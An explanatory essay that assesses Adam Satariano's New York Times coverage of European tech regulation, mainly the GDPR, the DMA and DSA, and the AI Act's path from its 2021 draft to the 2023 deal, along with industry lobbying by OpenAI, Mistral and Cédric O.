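# Adam Satariano's New York Times reporting on the EU AI Act and European tech regulation

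## What Satariano covers and the European laws involved

Adam Satariano is a London-based technology correspondent for The New York Times. Much of his reporting concerns how governments, especially the European Union, deal with large technology companies. The newspaper hired him in March 2018 from Bloomberg, the financial news agency, where he had worked for 11 years, first in San Francisco and from 2016 in London. Before that, he worked in Washington for Congressional Quarterly. *NY Times hires Bloomberg's Satariano to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018) includes the announcement by his new editor, who wrote that Europe was "setting the regulatory pace" on privacy and antitrust. He was originally assigned to cover European technology in general, but Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, now describes him as a correspondent focused on digital policy.

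Satariano often shares bylines, regularly with Paul Mozur, who for years reported on technology from Asia, and Cecilia Kang, who covers technology policy in Washington. The Japan Times, which republishes some of his work, lists articles on corporate lobbying in Brussels, the French AI company Mistral, Elon Musk's satellites and faked news presenters in pro-China videos. His longest-running subject is European law, and an article on a European law can cover any stage from the first draft to the final appeal.

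### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts and proposes laws. Each draft goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and to the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. (The European Council is a separate body of national leaders that does not vote on laws.) Parliament and the Council each amend the draft and settle on a position. Their negotiators then agree on a single text in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. The deal remains provisional until lawyers finalize the wording and both institutions vote again. The law then enters into force, though most of its duties apply later.

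Years can pass between the proposal of an EU law and the date companies must comply with it. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in December 2020, negotiators reached a deal in March 2022, and Parliament and Council held their final votes that July. The law entered into force in November 2022, and the largest companies had to obey its main rules from March 2024. A headline about Europe cracking down on Big Tech could refer to any of these five stages.

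### Three laws and their maximum fines

Before the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, Satariano wrote mostly about three laws. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data. They must tell people what they collect, let them see and correct it, and in many cases delete it on request. Data that leaves the EU must keep comparable protection. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

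The DMA is a competition law for a handful of very large companies, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" based on their size and number of users. It lists forbidden conduct in advance, whereas older competition law made regulators prove an abuse case by case, often over many years. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products or combine personal data from separate services without consent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and 20 percent for repeated violations.

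Its companion law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers illegal content and platform transparency. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal material, explain their decisions to remove posts, and avoid deceptive designs. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements, and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, described the idea behind both laws on the day the Commission proposed them: "the bigger they are, the more obligations they may have to fulfill" (Axios, *Europe triples down on tough rules for tech*, 2020).

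The laws also differ in who enforces them. The Commission polices gatekeepers under the DMA and takes the lead on the largest platforms under the DSA. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and Satariano found problems with that system.

### Privacy enforcement and Ireland's regulator

Users can complain under the GDPR to the regulator in their own country, but a cross-border case goes to the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU office. For Apple, Google, Meta and several others, that country is Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (a national agency, separate from the European Commission) investigates and sends a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries, who have four weeks to object. Regulators sometimes resolve objections through talks. When the Irish regulator fined Meta €17 million over a series of 2018 data breaches, two authorities objected,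 but the regulators reached a consensus after further talks, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. If talks fail, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, makes a decision that binds the Irish regulator.

In April 2020, almost two years after the GDPR took effect, Satariano (2020) reported in *Europe’s Privacy Law Hasn’t Shown Its Teeth, Frustrating Advocates* that Google was the only technology giant that had been fined under it. The fine was €50 million, about a tenth of Google's daily sales. Ireland was leading 127 investigations, more than any other country, but had issued no penalties. Its regulator had a budget of €16.9 million. It had asked for an increase of €5.9 million and got a third of that. Luxembourg's regulator, which supervises Amazon, had a budget of about €5.7 million, roughly what Amazon sold in ten minutes.

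Much of the budget data came from the campaigner Johnny Ryan. Satariano disclosed that Ryan worked for Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, and had filed his own complaint against Google in Ireland. Satariano also had support from regulators. In a survey of 30 countries, 21 said their resources were not enough, and the head of Germany's authority told him, "We have a lack of enforcement." Satariano's evidence that companies were stalling is thinner. He made the claim without attributing it to anyone, but the examples came from Helen Dixon, then the head of the Irish regulator, who had an obvious interest in explaining the delay. She said that Facebook had raised many procedural questions and that Google had been slow to declare where its European headquarters would be.

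Dixon also said that her office had grown from 27 people in 2017 to more than 140, and that the law required it to answer every complaint, of which there had been over 12,000 since 2018. She argued that advocates like Ryan were asking for investigations of whole industries, which the GDPR did not allow. She graded her office "A for effort" and "C-plus/B-minus in terms of output", and promised that fines were coming. An archived copy of the New York Times article shows that it first credited both California and New York with similar privacy laws. A day later, the sentence mentioned only California.

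Ireland was slow to issue fines, but it did fine Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021 and Instagram €405 million a year later. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which Ryan had joined by then, remained a severe critic of the regulator but praised it for the Instagram decision, because it forced the company to fix a problem that had exposed children to risk for years.

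The biggest test was the €1.2 billion fine on Meta in May 2023, a record at the time. It began with a 2013 complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. Schrems won twice at the EU's highest court, which struck down one transatlantic data agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. The second ruling also undermined the standard contracts that Facebook had kept as a backup (Fortune, 2023). In *Meta Fined $1.3 Billion for Violating E.U. Data Privacy Rules*, Satariano reported that Ireland's regulator had announced the penalty, and he called the decision "potentially one of the most consequential" in the law's first five years.

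The verb is well chosen, because Ireland had not wanted to fine Meta. Its draft decision would only have ordered the company to stop the transfers. Four other regulators objected that Meta should also be fined, the talks failed, and in April 2023 the European board instructed Ireland to add a fine. NE Herald's *Meta (formerly Facebook) slapped with record €1.2 Billion fine*, citing the news agency AFP, also described the board as the body that ordered the penalty. The Irish regulator replied that stopping the transfers was the remedy that mattered and that anything further would be disproportionate. Schrems thought the fine was low, since the legal maximum was above €4 billion.

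Later events give the Irish argument some force. The Christian Science Monitor's *EU draws the line on privacy* reported that Meta got five months to stop sending data and six to end the unlawful processing of data it had already moved. In July 2023, before either deadline, the Commission approved a third transatlantic agreement, which gave Meta a new legal basis for transfers. The hedge "potentially" was therefore right, because the order to stop, which could have changed how Facebook works in Europe, never had to take full effect.

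Ireland's record in other Meta cases is harder to defend. In January 2023 The Irish Times (2023) described the European board's findings on another Irish investigation, which had taken four and a half years, as a "damning report card". Regulators from nine countries had raised objections. The board ordered the Irish regulator to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data further. The regulator thought the board had overstepped its powers and challenged the order in court, but lost in January 2025. *Meta's Data Practices Under Scrutiny* (Tierney, 2025) analyses the judgment. Underfunding, the most prominent explanation in Satariano's 2020 article, cannot account for this dispute, because the Irish regulator and its counterparts disagreed about how far the law required them to go.

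### The DMA and DSA in practice

Satariano covered ideas in the DMA before the Commission proposed it. In June 2020 he reported that Germany's top court had backed the country's competition authority against Facebook, which had combined user data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. The DMA later applied a similar prohibition to gatekeepers in general. The Benton Institute, a US foundation for communications policy, lists the June 2020 article under his name.

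When negotiators agreed on the DMA in March 2022, Satariano called it the most sweeping piece of EU digital policy since the GDPR and wrote that it could "reshape app stores, online advertising, e-commerce, messaging services". The Week's *Europe ups the ante on regulation* quoted the report and highlighted that Apple would have to let Europeans download apps from other companies. His forecast about app stores proved sound two years later, in March 2024, when Apple opened iPhones in the EU to rival app stores. Many developers disliked the fees and conditions Apple attached, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

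The DSA has been more politically contentious. At the end of 2024, Satariano wrote about a transatlantic split over online speech in an article that The Japan Times ran as "Social media companies face global tug-of-war over free speech." He predicted that Donald Trump's return to the White House would widen the split. Musk's social network X, which the Commission had been investigating since December 2023, became the test case. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024, and The New York Times (2025) reported the following April that the EU was preparing major penalties.

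On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) lists three breaches. The Commission judged it deceptive that X sold its blue checkmark, once a sign that it had verified an account, to anyone who paid. It also found that X's archive of advertisements was not transparent enough and that X had failed to give researchers access to public data. None of the three breaches concerns which posts X must remove, though US officials have attacked the law as censorship. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

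Musk and X have asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest, to annul the decision. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied on 24 September 2026 to join the case on their side. The department accuses the Commission of pursuing American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman answered that it had "a lot of evidence" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*) and that the court would decide. The court had not ruled by then.

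### Two early overviews

Satariano's coverage included the accusation of censorship long before the DSA existed. "Europe Is Reining In Tech Giants. But Some Say It's Going Too Far.", from May 2019, gave most of its space to people who thought European rules were harming free expression. David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on free speech, warned of lower standards of protection. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, feared that the internet would differ from country to country. But a European commissioner defended government action against terrorist propaganda and election manipulation. Wolfgang Schulz, a German researcher, said his country's hate-speech law had not caused the widespread blocking some had expected, though he worried about letting companies decide what to block. The Sunday Guardian ran a syndicated version as *Europe is reining in tech giants*.

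The article's individual cases are weaker than its expert sources. Two of the three opening cases arose under national laws, in Spain and Germany, and only the third, about search results on a Dutch doctor, involved an EU privacy right. The main German example was Jörg Rupp, an activist whose account Twitter blocked over a satirical tweet. Satariano wrote in his own voice that German accounts were blocked because of the hate-speech law. A longer reprint, *Europe takes on big tech* (2019), includes Twitter's reply that it had blocked Rupp for breaking its terms of service, so the law's role is uncertain. The article also describes Cassandra Vera, a Spaniard convicted for jokes about the assassination of a member of Franco's dictatorship, as having a suspended sentence, although Spain's Supreme Court had acquitted her in early 2018.

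Two years later, the coverage emphasized that governments were gaining the upper hand. In *A Global Tipping Point for Reining In Tech Has Arrived*, Mozur, Kang, Satariano and David McCabe discussed China's record $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba alongside European regulatory plans and President Biden's appointment of officials hostile to tech monopolies. The passage reproduced in Benton Institute's *A Global Tipping Point for Reining In Tech Has Arrived* (2021) attributes regulation in the United States and Europe to worries about competition, misinformation and privacy, in Russia to a wish to silence protest, and in China to some of both.

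"Tipping point" was a bold phrase, and the American evidence for it has been mixed. The main bill in Congress against self-preferencing by large platforms failed at the end of 2022 without a vote of the full Senate. The courts went further, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In Europe, the article, which appeared on 20 April 2021, mentioned that the Commission was about to unveil rules for artificial intelligence, and the Commission published them the next day.

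## The AI Act from the 2021 draft to the 2023 deal

Satariano reported on the draft AI Act the day the Commission published it, 21 April 2021, in *Europe Proposes Strict Rules for Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasted the plan with the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission had warned companies that week against selling racially biased algorithms and a few cities had restricted police use of facial recognition.

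### A law about uses

The draft mostly regulated uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The Commission proposed to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and software that manipulates people subliminally in harmful ways. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies would have to make clear when people were talking to a chatbot, and anyone publishing a deepfake would have to label it. The draft set no requirements for most other software.

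Most of the text concerned high-risk systems, which the Commission defined mainly by listing areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to assess the risks, train the software on suitable data, document how it works, keep logs and make sure a person could overrule it. In most areas, companies would then check their own compliance, sign a declaration and register the product in a public database. The Commission could later add uses, but only within the eight areas already listed.

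Satariano reported that fines could reach 6 percent of global sales. That maximum applied to banned uses and to training high-risk systems on poor data. Fines would have been capped at 4 percent for most other violations and 2 percent for giving regulators false information.

*Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, described the plan as a direct challenge to the Silicon Valley view that law should leave new technology alone. Satariano sounded less certain that it could work. He told a colleague at the New York Times newsletter *On Tech* (2021) that AI could do great harm, but that "the harms are still mostly hypothetical. How do you regulate it?" The Commission dealt with this problem by listing the uses that already looked dangerous, which works only if someone can name a use of the next important product in advance.

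### The gap ChatGPT exposed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model could write a poem, summarize a medical file or rank job applicants, but OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. Because the draft tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, OpenAI would have had to do little more than disclose that ChatGPT was a machine. If a small company had then built a hiring tool on the model, it would have had to give regulators the risk assessments and documentation, even though it could not inspect the model's training.

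Satariano and Cecilia Kang described the gap a year later, in "How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms" (December 2023). They wrote that the European Council, by which they meant the Council of the EU, had just agreed to regulate general-purpose AI models when ChatGPT arrived. The order is slightly wrong, since the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) shows that ministers adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Still, the ministers were not reacting to the chatbot, because national ambassadors had approved the wording on 18 November, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) mentions months of negotiation before the vote.

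The Council's agreed position was modest, though. It would extend some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a separate legal act setting out how those duties would apply.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The first European authority to act against ChatGPT was Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which used the GDPR rather than the AI Act. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The New York Times report, which The Irish Times republished without a byline as *ChatGPT temporarily banned in Italy over privacy concerns* (2023), called this the first known case of a Western government blocking the chatbot over privacy. The regulator said that OpenAI had collected personal data unlawfully and had no system to keep minors from unsuitable material. It also cited a breach on 20 March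 that had exposed some users' payment details and, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the titles of their conversations. OpenAI had 20 days to respond.

On 12 April the regulator, the Garante, published its conditions in *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to explain on its website how it processed data and ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults. It had to let people correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them, or have the data erased if correction was impossible. It also had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used the service. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It could rely instead on consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires weighing the company's interest against the individual's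 rights.

Italians regained access to ChatGPT at the end of April, DW reported. OpenAI had met many of the regulator's objections and applied the changes across Europe, according to *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* from Privacy Laws & Business.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the regulator announced a €15 million fine. The Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, explains the reasoning. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no EU office, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized a Dublin subsidiary as OpenAI's European base, and from then on the Irish regulator had jurisdiction over the case. The Italian regulator argued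 that it could still punish earlier violations. The court disagreed because the regulator had not reached a final decision before the change.

The case therefore falls to the regulator whose slowness Satariano had reported in 2020. Italy's emergency order led to changes in a product within a month, while three years of ordinary procedure led to a fine that was overturned.

### The Parliament vote of June 2023

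Parliament responded to ChatGPT by rewriting the draft. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The first trilogue took place that evening, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

In *Europeans Take a Major Step Toward Regulating A.I.* (2023), Satariano explained that earlier versions of the act contained little about systems like ChatGPT. Parliament now wanted the makers of these systems to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used for training and to add safeguards against generating illegal content. Publishers supported the summaries, but developers called them technically infeasible. Satariano described Parliament's vote as one step in a longer process, and this time he named the Council correctly.

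Satariano wrote in the article that makers of risky AI systems would have to assess them before release, "akin to the drug approval process". The comparison does not hold, because a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product, whereas most makers of high-risk AI would certify themselves.

Parliament also went much further than the Commission on surveillance. Its text banned live facial recognition in public places, without the Commission's exceptions for police, and banned predictive policing based on profiling. It barred employers, schools, police and border guards from using software meant to read emotions. It also barred companies from scraping faces from the internet to build databases, as the American company Clearview AI had done. Parliament added the recommendation systems of major social networks to the high-risk list. Satariano called facial recognition a major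 area of debate, and negotiators were still fighting over it in December.

### Bletchley Park and the British approach

Britain, outside the EU, chose not to write an AI law. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set out principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and that November it hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

Satariano and his colleague Megan Specia covered the summit's first day in *Global leaders warn AI could cause 'catastrophic' harm*. At Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking center, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Satariano and Specia judged that the declaration fell short of setting specific policy goals, and quoted India's technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, who wanted a coalition of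 nations to set the rules instead of one or two countries.

Five weeks later, Satariano and Kang too harshly dismissed the summit as having produced an agreement to keep talking. On the second day, after the first report, several governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to do such tests. The arrangement was voluntary, but the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has become the summit's most durable result. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

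Legislation has moved more slowly. Keir Starmer's government took office in July 2024 promising to place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it never introduced an AI bill. Moore's *Keir Starmer says the UK is "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary"* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Starmer was still praising AI's effects on the country while urging technology companies to do more to protect people.

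His successor, Andy Burnham, sounds more alarmed. In October 2026 the government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on common safeguards at their summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he put this ahead of a domestic AI law, which has no timetable, and conceded that the cybersecurity bill does not fully address AI. The AI Security Institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

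After two changes of prime minister, Britain still relies on existing law and specialist regulators. Sunak's approach has lasted longer than his critics or successors seemed to want.

### The argument that governments cannot keep up

The article with Kang appeared on 6 December 2023, as the final talks on the AI Act began. It is partly a history, but the two reporters also argued in their own voice that AI was advancing too quickly and unpredictably for lawmakers to keep pace. They wrote that officials' ignorance of the technology, slow bureaucracies and the fear of stifling useful products made it even harder to keep up.

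The European part starts in mid-2018, when 52 experts chosen by the Commission met at a Brussels hotel. The reporters described them as academics, computer scientists and lawyers, although the official list also included employees of Google, IBM and SAP. The group first considered ethics guidelines. Its coordinator, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, recalled that members then began to ask what would happen if people ignored the guidelines. In 2019 the group made 33 recommendations, including more oversight of harmful systems. The Commission then decided to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself.

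Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, told the reporters that he had sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft. He objected that the law ignored anything missing from its high-risk list, which left out ChatGPT and most other AI systems. He was speaking with hindsight, and his comments presumably did not name ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released. But the flaw is plain in the 2021 text, and OpenAI had presented GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. Before ChatGPT appeared, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had also wanted the law to cover such models.

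This testimony supports the thesis less than it seems to. If an adviser and a leading lawmaker both saw the gap, the speed of the technology cannot be the whole explanation. The Commission chose to regulate AI by use, for the defensible reason that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, but it underestimated how much that choice would leave out.

The American part is about dependence on the industry. Microsoft and Google had 169 lobbyists between them, many of whom discussed AI legislation with lawmakers or the White House in the first half of 2023. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met more than 100 members of Congress. The lobbyist figures come from official disclosures and are solid, but they measure access. Congress had passed no AI law in which the companies' influence could be traced.

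Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave a more revealing account. He said officials had asked leading companies to draft their own safety commitments, and the commerce secretary had returned Microsoft's suggestions with a request for more. He was delighted with the process. The commitments the White House announced in July were voluntary and included outside testing, which most of the companies were already doing. President Biden added an executive order in October 2023, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the American evidence for the thesis has grown stronger since publication.

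The reporters also covered international cooperation on AI. In May 2023, American and European officials met in Luleå, Sweden, where Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of digital policy, announced that the two sides would release a shared code of conduct for AI within weeks. Months later, they had not released one. A Commission spokesman pointed to a voluntary code that the G7 countries had published in October. That code had American support and covered much of the same ground, but it was not the one Vestager had promised.

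The weaker example is a quarrel at the same meeting, described by only one unnamed attendee. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, reportedly criticized European rules that could hurt American companies, and Thierry Breton replied that Washington could not dictate European policy. The State Department said Blinken had called for a unified approach, which is not a full denial.

The Commission answered the main charge by saying that the AI Act was flexible enough for future developments and friendly to innovation. The 2021 draft does not support the claim of flexibility, because its list could grow only within fixed areas, and lawmakers had to add new rules to cover the models behind ChatGPT. But two days after the article appeared, negotiators agreed on a law that covered general-purpose AI models, just over a year after ChatGPT's release and despite opposition from France, Germany and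 Italy.

Other governments had moved even faster. Italy acted against ChatGPT within four months of its release, and China had binding rules for generative AI in force by August 2023. The article mentioned China's restrictions only in passing, although they don't fit a claim about governments in general. The reporters did document well how slow lawmaking is when 27 governments and a parliament have to agree.

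Their warning that the law would not take effect for at least 18 months has proved more accurate. The first bans applied sooner, after 14 months, in February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems, the core of the original design, will not apply until December 2027.

### The deal of 8 December 2023

Satariano reported the agreement in *E.U. Agrees on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2023). The talks had lasted three days, with a 22-hour session that began on Wednesday afternoon and a final session on Friday. There was no public text, so he attributed some details to officials and earlier drafts. He noted that the law still needed final approval, which Parliament gave in March 2024 and the Council in May.

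Under the 2023 deal, makers of the largest general-purpose systems would face new transparency requirements. The maximum fine would be 7 percent of global sales, up from 6 percent in the 2021 draft. The draft had applied the top rate to both banned uses and poor training data, but the deal kept it only for banned uses. Most other violations would carry fines of up to 3 percent.

Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition. Police may use it to look for victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Satariano summarized this as a restriction with "certain safety and national security exemptions". The national security exemption is broader than it sounds, because the AI Act does not apply to national security.

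He also wrote, without attributing the claim to a source, that the law set a new global benchmark. This was a forecast, because nobody had copied the law yet. South Korea passed a broad AI law a year later, but Britain and the United States have not.

Satariano's doubts about enforcement were better founded. Regulators in 27 countries would have to apply the law, and they would need to hire experts while budgets were tight. Companies would probably challenge the rules in court. He noted that critics had found the GDPR unevenly enforced, a problem he had covered himself. He also quoted Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who said the deal would be meaningless without strong enforcement. National governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the law, and many missed the deadline.

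## How companies and governments pushed to loosen the AI Act

### Sam Altman's European tour

In May 2023, three weeks before Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, Sam Altman of OpenAI toured Europe and met political leaders in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and Britain. He did not visit Brussels that week, according to Daily Sabah (2023). In London, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the law but could "cease operating" in the EU if it failed (Perrigo, 2023). He worried mainly that the law might class OpenAI's large models as high-risk systems.

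Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner, accused Altman of attempting blackmail by threatening to leave Europe. Two days after making the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). He and Breton met in June and agreed that they were aligned on regulation, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. The threat was probably never serious, since leaving would have given up a market of more than 500 million people to Google, as The Decoder (2023) pointed out.

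OpenAI's quieter lobbying is better evidence of what it wanted. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time magazine, used Commission documents to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. Parliament's text later included several changes that OpenAI had proposed, according to Fudzilla's summary. Other companies wanted the same changes, so the overlap does not prove that OpenAI caused them. Satariano and Cecilia Kang later reported on Altman's meetings with members of Congress, but Time did most of the reporting on his dealings with Brussels.

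### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament's June 2023 text would have required every developer of a general-purpose AI model to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and would face no fines at first. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, which the AI Act already covered, and that untested rules would hurt Europe's few AI developers.

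Two of those developers had lobbied hard. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between the German company Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, and this became the German position. In France, President Macron invited the founders of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce policy based on it the next.

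These records show that companies had access to officials, and the similarity of their arguments suggests that the companies influenced the officials. But the German economy ministry had wanted a higher profile in AI since April, and both governments had their own industrial reasons to protect local companies.

Parliament's negotiators replied that the small businesses building on a model could not meet all the obligations alone, so the model's developer had to meet some of them. They also distrusted voluntary promises. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, said that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023).

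The December deal gave each side part of what it wanted. All developers of general-purpose AI models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

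The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations (individual additions and multiplications). A standard estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would fall below it, at about 6 × 10^24. A developer over the threshold must notify the Commission but can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks.

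Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training data.

Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for Big Tech and wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold. Dozens of models have since passed it. France and its allies won much lighter duties for most developers but failed to prevent binding duties backed by fines.

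### Mistral and the European champion

*Europe's A.I. 'Champion' Sets Sights on Tech Giants in U.S.*, published by The New York Times in April 2024, profiled Mistral, the year-old French company at the centre of the dispute. Reprints carry no byline, but The Japan Times lists a Mistral article among Satariano's work, which supports crediting him alongside Liz Alderman, a correspondent in Paris.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, worked at Google DeepMind until shortly before he founded the company. He told the newspaper that without a European champion, the United States would set the road map for AI, and that "we can't have a strategic dependency." He also argued that models shape how people understand the world and that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways". The long reprint in DT Next, *Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US*, gives reasons to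 doubt that Mistral could be that champion. Mistral had raised about €500 million, compared with $13 billion for OpenAI, and its recurring revenue was "several million".

Mensch wanted light regulation, above all for open models. The profile defines these as systems whose programming code anyone can copy, but the important part of what Mistral releases is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, others can run and modify the model on their own computers.

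OpenAI and Anthropic considered open models dangerous because people could use them to spread disinformation or even create weapons. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but can do neither once the model's weights are public. Users can also retrain an open model to drop its safeguards. Supporters of open models reply that outside researchers can examine them for faults and that businesses can adopt them cheaply.

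Mensch dismissed the safety argument as the work of "a fear-mongering lobby", naming Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which he said wanted rules that would squash rivals. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a commercial motive does not make the safety argument false, and Mensch had a commercial motive too. It was also awkward for him to name Microsoft, which had taken a small stake in Mistral that February.

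Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral and agreed to distribute its models. Corporate Europe Observatory relayed the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's question about whether the companies were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied for lighter rules in the name of European independence. People involved in the talks had told him that Microsoft and Google lobbied less toward the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The timing suggests a connection, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and nobody has shown that it acted for Microsoft.

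The deal also raised doubts about Mistral's commitment to openness because the company released several closed models and sold them through Microsoft's cloud. Mensch replied that Mistral remained committed to open source and sold paid products to earn revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

### Cédric O's interests

The profile discloses the essential conflict of interest, describing Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, as an adviser to Mistral who owned shares in it and led its lobbying. DT Next's version ends with O saying that Mistral's success would benefit all of Europe. It doesn't mention the size of his stake or the controversy about it in France.

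Other outlets went further. France's ethics authority for public officials had barred O from lobbying or owning technology shares for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory says the lobbying ban covered only his former colleagues in government. It also wrote that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, though this was apparently their value on paper after a funding round. In the Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time, denied it and pointed to the ethics authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest. The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding against him (Electron Libre, *The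 HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*, 2024).

O gave his side under oath on 13 May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the inquiry's chairman said that O, a co-founder of Mistral, had stopped advising the company in February 2024, two months before the profile called him an adviser.

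When the rapporteur suggested that O's views had changed with his job, O replied that they had not changed "one iota". He said he had always thought Europe was too afraid of innovation, and that the rules he objected to had only appeared in September 2023. He objected to regulating a model's training power regardless of whether the model was used for weather research, medicine or cat videos. He argued that nobody regulates hammers, though the law forbids hitting people with them, and the rapporteur answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

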